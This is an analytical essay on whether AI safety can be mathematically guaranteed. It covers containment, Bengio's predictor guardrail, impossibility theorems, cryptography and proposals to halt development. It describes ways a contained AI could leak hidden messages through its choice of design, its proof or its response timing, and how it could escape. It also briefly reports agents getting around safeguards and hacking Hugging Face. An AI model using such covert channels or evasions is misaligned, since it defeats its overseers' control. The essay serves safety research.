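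As AI takes over the search for proofs, people must rely more on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, wants tools that help people audit these by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. According to the plan, a stored theorem is also true only "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". When a company sends a design to a regulator, the regulator also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about this design rather than a different one.

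The container also has to keep the AI from escaping. Dalrymple calls this the easy part, and thinks containers could be secure against superintelligent AI for at least 20 or 30 years. But he also says that today's technology cannot reach the highest level on the AI security scale used by the research organisation RAND. Until it can, the possibility of escape adds to the second term of the bound, however good the proofs are.

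### Problems with one right answer

A design can meet its specification and still contain something nobody asked for. If a billion different mask designs would all pass, the AI could send out about 30 bits of information by choosing among them, enough for a six-letter password. It could use those bits to leave instructions for another AI or engrave a hidden message for an employee.

Dalrymple's remedy is to give the AI only problems that have exactly one correct answer. Countless designs would satisfy a request for a mask below a certain weight and cost. Asking for the lightest of these leaves far fewer, and people can add tiebreakers to choose among them, such as the smoothest shape and then the most even curvature. Dalrymple imagines a ranked list of about fifty tiebreakers, most of which nobody would care about for their own sake. The AI then has to prove that exactly one design ranks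 first, so its only choice is whether to answer.

A theorem can have many proofs, so an AI could hide a message in the proof instead of the design. The checker would therefore have to read the proof inside the container and release only the design. The time the AI takes to answer could also carry information, unless the container releases every answer on a fixed schedule.

Uniqueness also doesn't protect against a bad specification. If the specification doesn't rule out toxic materials, the only mask that meets it might poison its wearer. Dalrymple therefore limits the method to uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a safety hazard.

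Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind account for 5 to 12% of GDP. This is a personal guess, since he gave no calculation in the interview. It counts tasks for which people could in principle write a good enough specification, given enough time. Even if the top figure is right, the method would not cover 88% of the economy. A developer who kept to problems with unique answers would give up most of what advanced AI could earn, and rivals might not accept the same limit.

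### A guarantee about the AI itself

The container is for an AI that may be hostile. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hopes instead to build an AI that has no goals, and so no reason to be hostile. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that systems trained to imitate people and achieve results can quietly develop goals that their designers never intended. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

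*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Developers would train it on data that separates measured facts from things people have said. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but would not present that claim as a fact. The predictor would then learn to explain why people make such claims rather than to repeat them. Similarly, it would treat a story in which a character lies to stay alive as evidence about people rather than as behavior to copy.

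The predictor is trained to give the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from fixed starting assumptions and fixed data. Nothing in its training may depend on what its answers cause. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank. The predictor may take this into account, but its developers must not reward it because the bank failed, or choose between two versions of it based on what happened after their release.

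A separate program, the guardrail, then checks each of the predictor's answers before release. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, compared with withholding it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. The remaining danger is that the predictor underestimates harm so consistently that the guardrail releases answers that cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would multiply the odds of the harm by more than a chosen factor.

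Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictor's settings are still random. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply the share in any band. Then:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

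The proof takes a few lines. Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *R*. Training multiplies that share by at most *C*, so afterward it is at most *C* × *R*. This bound holds in every band, so it also holds overall. If *R* is one in a billion and training can multiply the share by a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 100% and the theorem gives no protection.

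The guarantee therefore depends on *C* and *R*, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They argue that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards danger, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They also argue that *R* should be small because a serious disaster would take many coordinated errors.

Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Real errors often have a common cause. If 1% of predictors wrongly treated flattery as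 harmless, and this one mistake led to all 10,000 errors, *R* would be at least 1%. In the paper's appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors resemble common ones.

Tests could show that *R* is too large, if testers found many dangerous predictors in one band, but not that it is small enough. The certificate for the fault count is more useful in this respect, because anyone can check it for a particular machine. The theorem about the predictor is about the training process, and can't be used to tell whether a given predictor is dangerous.

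Bengio and colleagues are clear about what they have not established. Their guarantee leaves out:

- harm from honest mistakes, when the predictor lacks data or computing power
- people who misuse an honest predictor, or feed it deceptive questions
- starting assumptions or data that someone has rigged
- AI agents that developers build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

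The theorem also measures danger by the judgment of the ideal reasoner, who may be wrong. Suppose the data lead this reasoner to believe that a fault count rises with probability 0.2, when the true probability is 0.4. A predictor that repeats the mistake still counts as honest and can be classed as safe under the theorem. The paper also gives no finished method for building the system that sorts facts from claims, though it lists what the system must do.

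Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that does not assume *C* is small. As training continues, the predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, so its guardrail eventually becomes as safe as the ideal reasoner's. This assumes that the ideal guardrail is safe enough over a whole deployment, which designers would have to check separately, because small risks from many answers could add up to a large one. The result also holds only in the limit, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop training and release the predictor.

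## The case that no useful guarantee is possible

Some critics of designs like these argue on logical grounds that nobody can prove a truly general AI safe. Others accept that such proofs could exist in theory, but doubt that anyone can describe the physical world, or harm, well enough for the proofs to matter.

### Rice's theorem

The argument from logic usually starts with a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never sending an order to launch a missile. The theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

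The reason is that such an algorithm could also tell whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936. Suppose someone had a perfect missile checker and wanted to know whether a long search would ever end. They could write a program that runs the search and launches a missile if it ends. The new program is dangerous only if the search ends, so they could use the checker to find out whether it does.

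This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove that particular programs are safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that adds two numbers and stops will never launch a missile. A checker that may answer "don't know" is also still possible. It can accept only programs that come with a valid proof, though it will then reject some safe programs that nobody has managed to prove safe. Steve Omohundro similarly replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design software so that a proof is possible.

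Gödel's incompleteness theorem leads to a similar objection with a similar answer. In any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof, so an AI might be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Its developers could then choose a different design that they can prove safe. Neither theorem settles whether any provably safe design would be powerful enough to be worth building. Two recent papers offer mathematical reasons to think that none would be.

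### A puzzle that a truthful AI cannot solve

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use three strict definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

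They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version of the proof, someone writes a program that asks the AI whether that same program will stop. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever. If the AI answers anything else, the program stops at once. A safe AI can't answer yes, because that would make its answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove this by following the same reasoning, but the AI can never give the right answer. Retraining the AI to handle this program doesn't help, because someone can write a new program that asks the retrained AI about itself.

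Panigrahy and Sharan also try a looser, probabilistic definition of safety. Under it, if the AI answers "it stops" 60% of the time when asked about a program, the program must actually stop between 35% and 85% of the time. Even so, for any AI that meets this definition and always finishes its own calculations, there is a program that stops at least 99% of the time, yet the AI always answers "don't know" when asked about it.

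The result does not rule out a guarantee about ordinary use. An AI could be wrong on fewer than one in a million of the questions people actually ask and still fail this puzzle. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that less strict definitions might allow all three properties at once. But they suggest that very general systems may sometimes face questions about themselves.

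The impossibility argument doesn't rule out a guarantee against harm either. An AI that answers "don't know" to a puzzle harms nobody. It only stops counting as an AGI, since one unsolved puzzle is enough to disqualify it. People have the same limitation. If Alice never makes a false claim, and a program stops unless she says that it will, then everyone except Alice can correctly say that it will stop. This limitation doesn't make Alice dangerous or much less useful.

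### Whether a proof can survive self-improvement

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the more ambitious claim that no algorithm can certify a general AI as safe once and for all. The paper represents safety as a set of acceptable behaviours, and self-improvement as an update rule that turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the check may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

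The main theorem concerns what happens after that moment. It assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, not on how its code is written. Whether the update leaves a program's safety unchanged is then also a property of that program's behaviour. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, Rice's theorem applies, and no algorithm can answer correctly for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and classes every such system as narrow, which would include an unchanging AI that outperformed people at everything.

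The conclusion also goes further than the theorem, because it is about programs that someone has already certified as safe, while the theorem is about all programs. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it answers every question, and after the update it can answer only one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about every certified program.

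The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers question 0 correctly, and an update makes it finish its calculation for question 1 first. The updated program is safe only if that calculation ends, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether it will.

But developers can choose the update rule, and the theorem assumes one that makes some safe programs unsafe. The Singularity Institute had a different rule in mind, under which an AI changes itself only when it has proved the change harmless. If the proofs are sound, every version of a safe system is then safe, even if its behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restrictions can avoid the theorem, and describes what they cost:

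- If the AI may make only certain kinds of change, it loses every improvement of any other kind.
- If it must prove that each step is safe, it loses the safe steps whose proofs are too long.
- If it must stop after each change until a checker has approved the new version, it is out of action in the meantime.

These drawbacks could matter a great deal in a race, because a rival that refuses to accept them may improve faster, but they do not make a guarantee impossible.

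The paper argues that accepting a statistical guarantee doesn't help either. For any finite set of tests, there is a program that passes them all and fails on the next input, and if the testers add that input, the next version can fail on another. This is a sound warning about tests, but the paper extends it to every checker that works in limited time, because such a checker can observe only part of a program's behaviour. A checker can also read the code, however. If a program doubles whole numbers, a line of algebra is enough to prove that the result is always even, for infinitely many inputs. Similarly, the danger score for the fault count covers unlimited time, though it requires checking only a single step. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a probabilistic guarantee that rests on a proof instead of a sample.

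Gumbau Mezquita also objects to having one AGI supervise another, since the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a problem for plans in which an AI's judgment is the final safeguard, but less of one for plans that rely on a small program to check proofs, because the checker doesn't have to be as capable as the AI that finds the proofs.

### Physics, definitions and unpredictable minds

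Goertzel's objections were mostly practical. In his essay for IEET, he pointed out that real computers are physical objects and that scientists sometimes revise the laws of physics, which could make a proof irrelevant. He added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have laws that cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that the gaps concern things like black holes and the early universe. History partly supports this reply, since Einstein's corrections to Newton's laws did not make existing bridges unsafe. But knowing the basic laws is different from having a model that engineers can use. Even for something as familiar as freezing water, scientists rely on experiments to choose which approximations to make.

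An AI might also find physical effects that its overseers had missed. Ammann largely concedes this, and intends guaranteed safe AI for systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An intelligence explosion might soon produce systems that can do this. The guarantee would then cover only the early part of the singularity, unless people used that time to prepare something better.

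Goertzel's second objection was that nobody can turn "safety" into a precise goal. He argued that people understand human values largely through experience and empathy, so the best way to teach them to an AI is probably to interact with it, which doesn't lend itself to proof. Precise wording is difficult even in mathematics. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about AI's discoveries in cryptography, machine-checked proofs are still highly sensitive to how someone has formulated the theorem, and checking the formulation often takes a human expert.

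Ammann replies that a specification can forbid certain states of a particular system, such as an overloaded power line, without capturing human values. Ammann concedes that this won't work for a chatbot, because ordinary language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. A formal specification also seems out of reach for anything that depends on how individual people will react. Guaranteed safe AI therefore offers no proof that an AI won't manipulate people, so it has to keep a manipulative AI from talking to them.

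Goertzel also suspected that any mind that used limited computing power efficiently would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build. His evidence was a reading of neuroscience and his own design work, which is weak support for a claim about all possible minds. Still, Ammann and Omohundro agree that proofs about the inner workings of today's large models are impractical. They would instead put the proof in a gatekeeper between the model and the world. Like a zookeeper building a wall to contain a tiger, they wouldn't need to predict the model's next move, but they would need to know the limits of what it can do.

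### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, who criticizes both guaranteed safe AI and Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals, doubts that anyone could have that kind of knowledge about the threats that matter most. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal methods to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but their proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

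Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, scientists would have to simulate it inside a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and the body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and when researchers at Google mapped just one-millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

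Ammann answers that a guarantee needs a cautious bound instead of a precise prediction. Scientists might be able to show that a virus cannot infect people by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and finding no pair that would let the virus in. For each pair, they would have to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too. Ammann concedes that the wider defence system built on this idea is beyond current capabilities. Even a perfect test would cover only one route to harm. Dickson notes that someone could use gene editing to put a dangerous sequence directly into human cells.

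Omohundro's solution leaves most of the biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences that a synthesiser may make, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That theorem is much easier to prove, but people would have to rely on the board's judgment that every sequence on the list is safe.

Dickson also expects any guarantees about physical systems to be approximate and short-lived. Ammann accepts that they may be short-lived but thinks they could still be useful. One design pairs an advanced AI with a simple backup controller. The system checks that the backup could still bring everything to safety a couple of steps from now, and hands over control if it couldn't, so the proof only has to cover a short period. This could work for a power grid, where the backup can undo most mistakes, but it would not work for an AI whose next step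 might be to release a virus, because the backup couldn't undo that.

A proof also might not describe the machine that someone has bought. Dickson points out that checking this could mean taking the machine apart, down to its transistors. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also need good reason to believe that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

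A software developer in the discussion raised a problem that is harder to answer. Engineers can prove that a program is secure against attack, but proving that it won't damage something else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database, and the proof can't include the code of every computer on the internet.

Omohundro would instead make the world's infrastructure so secure that an AI couldn't break it. When another participant suggested that an AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, Omohundro conceded that this might be a huge problem. Omohundro's plans for lasting safety require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. Omohundro expects the greatest danger to come before that infrastructure exists, which is when a guarantee of safe passage would have to work.

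### Closed domains and open ones

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, complains that advocates of the approach argue inconsistently. He says they use closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but argue that guarantees are important because of the dangers of advanced AI, which operates in an open world. He admits that the two arguments often come from different people.

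The complaint is largely fair. The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", whereas Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for uses such as electrical grids and supply chains, and says it would not solve AI risk as a whole. Another critic asked what share of valuable work the method could cover. Dalrymple's later guess of 5 to 12% of GDP partly answers that question.

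Ammann argues that many narrow guarantees could add up to broad protection. If engineers proved that all critical software was free of exploitable bugs, a hostile AI would have far fewer ways to do harm. They have already done something like this for seL4, the core of an operating system. This is a good argument for doing the work, but it doesn't show that a useful guarantee is possible, because secure power grids would make a catastrophe less likely without putting any proven limit on its probability.

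Hatfield-Dodds also thinks it absurd to expect world models that are both reliably cautious and informative. A model can easily be cautious by allowing for every possibility, but then it can't show that anything is safe. One of Ammann's examples illustrates the difficulty. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation where three extra springs stood in for the soft rubber on the bat. This simple model was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no proved limit on its error, so it couldn't support a guarantee.

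Hatfield-Dodds is less persuasive when he argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor an AI while it runs. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring is meant to detect when it isn't.

A working demonstration would change his mind. In early 2025, one defender of the approach replied that the paper was less than a year old. That was a reasonable answer then, but it becomes weaker every year.

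### Cryptography as a test of assumptions

Ammann argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. Cryptographers have worked this way for decades. Their security proofs, like Rabin's in 1979, usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard. Pimpale (2026) explains in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately over the internet, depends on unproven assumptions. The main evidence for them is that capable people have tried and failed to solve the underlying mathematical problems.

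Researchers now also use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, one of RESI's founders, judged that threatening real systems this way would take astronomical computing resources (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

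A more serious announcement followed on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies had told the US government about them, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

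The statement does not name the algorithms or explain how much easier they have become to break. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) distinguishes these weaknesses from the attack published on 30 November, which concerned encryption built for the quantum era. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a round-up of reactions, includes advice from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of public-key cryptography, needed attention. His advice is about what to replace and doesn't establish that anyone has broken either kind.

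Nothing in the announcement suggests that a proof was wrong. If a problem turns out to be easier than people assumed, breaking the system would still mean solving it, but the theorem offers less protection than they thought. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the affected algorithms had security proofs of this kind.

Still, the episode is a warning for anyone who hopes to guarantee the safety of AI. Decades of failed attacks by people were good evidence of what people could do, but weaker evidence of what AI could do. Similarly, thousands of scientists might approve the assumptions of a world model, and a more capable AI might then find an exception they had all missed. The assumptions of cryptography are also unusually simple and precise, and experts have spent their careers attacking them. Assumptions about power grids or human cells would be messier and would probably get less scrutiny.

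Encouragingly, cryptographers had written down what each system depended on, and had already developed replacements that depend on different mathematics. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the real measure of readiness as the ability to switch algorithms quickly, rather than faith in any one of them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new algorithms was already under way, unless AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Goldwasser thinks AI could also help establish fundamental limits on what it takes to break a system, which might turn some of today's assumptions into theorems.

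But a replacement protects only what people encrypt after they switch. In its advisory of 2 December, which Tsai quotes, the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Similarly, if a guarantee for an AI rests on a false assumption, the developers can repair the guarantee only if they find the mistake before the AI does something they can't undo.

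## The case that guarantees will come too late unless development stops

Even a guarantee with sound assumptions is useless if it arrives after the deadline. The best-documented attempt to have one ready in time is Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that David Dalrymple led until 2026 and Nora Ammann now directs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, backed it with £59 million for work from mid-2024 to late 2027. By the halfway point, the programme's leaders had given up hope that governments would agree in time to require what it was building.

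### What the programme set out to do

The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work, in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, behind a gatekeeper that gave a mathematical guarantee of safety. The plan was then to use these demonstrations to build political agreement that nobody should deploy powerful AI without a gatekeeper. Safe passage depended on that agreement, because a gatekeeper on a British power grid does not constrain an AI that someone runs without one in another country.

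ARIA divided the work into three strands. The first developed mathematical languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs. The second was to give £18 million to a single nonprofit, with strict security and governance, to develop AI that could use those tools. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for this strand. The third was to apply the results in industry.

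### Why it changed course

ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, showed the same trend. Commercial models would soon have many of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop. Dalrymple told colleagues that the programme would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once.

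The money went to the tools instead. Proof now looked more feasible, because AI companies were about to supply something the programme had expected to pay for, but the same progress also brought the deadline closer.

The applications strand changed for a gloomier reason. It was meant to show a much safer way to offer AI to customers than a general-purpose chat service, in the hope that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. According to Ammann, rapid progress ended that hope.

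In May 2026, Ammann published a revised plan, saying it had changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now tries to make society harder to damage, whoever is running the dangerous AI, and has started with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favourite test case was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

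An American military research programme called HACMS has already put formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such proofs have taken far more work for larger systems, which is the problem Ammann hopes AI will solve. The teams Ammann now funds will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify. This is a sensible check because a competent attacker will look for a false assumption rather than a flaw in the proof.

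Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. That is normal for a research programme, but it fits badly with a deadline that may be only a few years away. The revised plan also leaves open whether leading AI models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Technically feasible, politically dead

In the mid-2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said more bluntly that if the tools were to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence, they needed to be ready already. When he wrote the first version of the plan in 2022, he expected it to take 5 to 10 years, which would mean finishing between 2027 and 2032. Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, thought the plan was hopeless because he expected it to take 30 to 60 years, which would mean finishing between 2052 and 2082.

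So even the optimist's schedule is too slow, and the work may take longer than that. Dalrymple says it is on schedule to produce some useful tools by the end of 2027, but in mid-2026 it was still mostly theory, including a document of several hundred pages on how to combine different kinds of mathematical model. The full plan also needs scientists to audit a model of much of the physical world, and Leahy could still be right about how long that takes.

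Dalrymple still thinks the plan is technically feasible, but he has given up on its political premise that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use this method or an equivalent one. His main reason is a late 2025 Reuters report about a huge Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. That dependence gives the United States and its allies some control over who can train the largest models. If China's leaders believe they will soon escape it, they have less reason to accept a slowdown. Dalrymple thinks this belief is enough to prevent such an agreement, whether or not the project succeeds.

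His other reason concerns how dangerous governments think AI is. If everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, he says, it would be very easy to agree not to build it. Suppose a government expects to be 10% better off after a race than after an agreed halt, as long as there is no catastrophe. If it puts the risk at 5%, racing is worth 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 times as much as halting, so it races. At 50%, racing is worth 0.55 times as much, and the government should be eager to agree to a halt. Dalrymple thinks perceptions of the risk have been falling since about 2024, and his own estimate is now below 5%.

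This is worse than an ordinary arms race, in which both sides would like to stop but neither trusts the other. Proofs and inspections can reduce mistrust, but they don't help when a government or company would rather race than have everyone slow down, and Dalrymple thinks some would. He does think the United States and China could agree to offer their most capable models only to vetted organisations, because both could keep racing under that agreement.

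### Whether developers would adopt guarantees

Developers might still adopt guarantees voluntarily if governments won't require them, but so far they have agreed to other measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls on the most advanced models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. It doesn't require a proof, or even a stated limit on the probability of harm. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

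Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and how fast the most advanced AI may progress. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that governments should be able to block the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. These proposals would restrict the companies a good deal and produce much of the evidence for a safety case, but Amodei thinks nobody can reduce the risks to zero, only make them very small.

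A stronger guarantee might spread through competition for staff. Amodei says that when Anthropic hires people who came because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, and a practice spreads more easily when rivals can copy it while giving up little. They would have to give up far more to restrict a model to problems with unique answers.

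Besides the restrictions, developers have other, better reasons to adopt the tools. ARIA plans to release its toolkit for free, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models with it. A model can learn to pass a set of tests by cheating, but it's much harder to cheat a proof checker, which requires proof that a program works in every case. Models trained this way should write more secure software. They would probably also be more capable, which could bring the deadline forward again.

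### Proofs between machines

Dalrymple now expects dangerous AI to escape human control whatever anyone does, but he also expects a lot of trustworthy AI to exist. He wants the trustworthy systems to form a coalition that stops the others from causing a catastrophe. The tools from Safeguarded AI would help the coalition's members prove things to each other.

Suppose one company's AI finds a flaw in the software that runs hospitals and offers a repair to an AI that works for the hospitals. The second AI cannot tell whether the first is honest. If the repair comes with a proof that it closes the flaw and changes nothing else, the second AI can check the proof and install the repair without trusting the sender. Dalrymple expects such exchanges to involve enormous numbers of AI systems, so the programme is building a shared database that checks proofs piece by piece while many contributors work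 on them.

But a proof about a repair doesn't establish the intentions of whoever wrote it. The coalition depends on most of its members being trustworthy, which is what a guarantee about AI was supposed to establish. Dalrymple expects most of them to be trustworthy because of how recent models have behaved, not because of a theorem.

Dalrymple also argues that good AIs will cooperate more easily than bad ones, because they have roughly the same goals, while each rogue AI has different ones. But an incident in 2026 suggests that AIs breaking the rules can also work together when they share a goal. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, a California legislator, cites reports that OpenAI's agents got around their safeguards, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents all came from one developer, so Dalrymple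 could still be right about rogue AIs with different origins.

### Moving the deadline

Others agree that guarantees will come too late but conclude that governments should postpone the deadline. MIRI came to this view after spending much of its history on the mathematics of safe AI. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time.

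In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's staff say they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. They expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. They think a sufficiently aggressive government response could prevent this.

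The demand for a halt reached a much wider public in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. The statement, printed in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute has since collected more than 71,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and prominent figures from the political left and right among the signatories.

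Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that 64% of people in the organisers' own polling agreed with the statement, while 5% supported the status quo. Some caution is warranted because advocates commissioned the poll and agreeing with a statement requires no commitment, but a gap of 59 points is too large to attribute to wording alone.

The statement doesn't require a proof. Scientists could reach a consensus because someone had proved a system safe or because years of tests had gone well, and they could be wrong in either case. One advantage of a proof is that sceptics could check it themselves, though they would still argue about its assumptions.

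Andrea Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to ban superintelligence, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that they should act at once rather than wait for "another warning shot". Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that lawmakers in the United States and Britain had already proposed bans.

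The necessary length of a halt depends on how long research on guarantees takes. If the halt began in 2027 and the research continued at the pace Dalrymple predicted, five years would be enough. At the pace Leahy predicted, the halt would have to last between 25 and 55 years. A five-year halt that ended without a guarantee might still be worth having, but the world would face the same choice in 2032.

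### Whether a halt could be enforced

Four members of MIRI's staff have drafted a treaty to answer the usual objection to stopping, that somebody would cheat. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition and bring in all the others, by offering access to AI and security where possible and imposing sanctions where necessary.

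The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10²²** | No approval or monitoring |
| **From 10²² to 10²⁴** | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| **Above 10²⁴** | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

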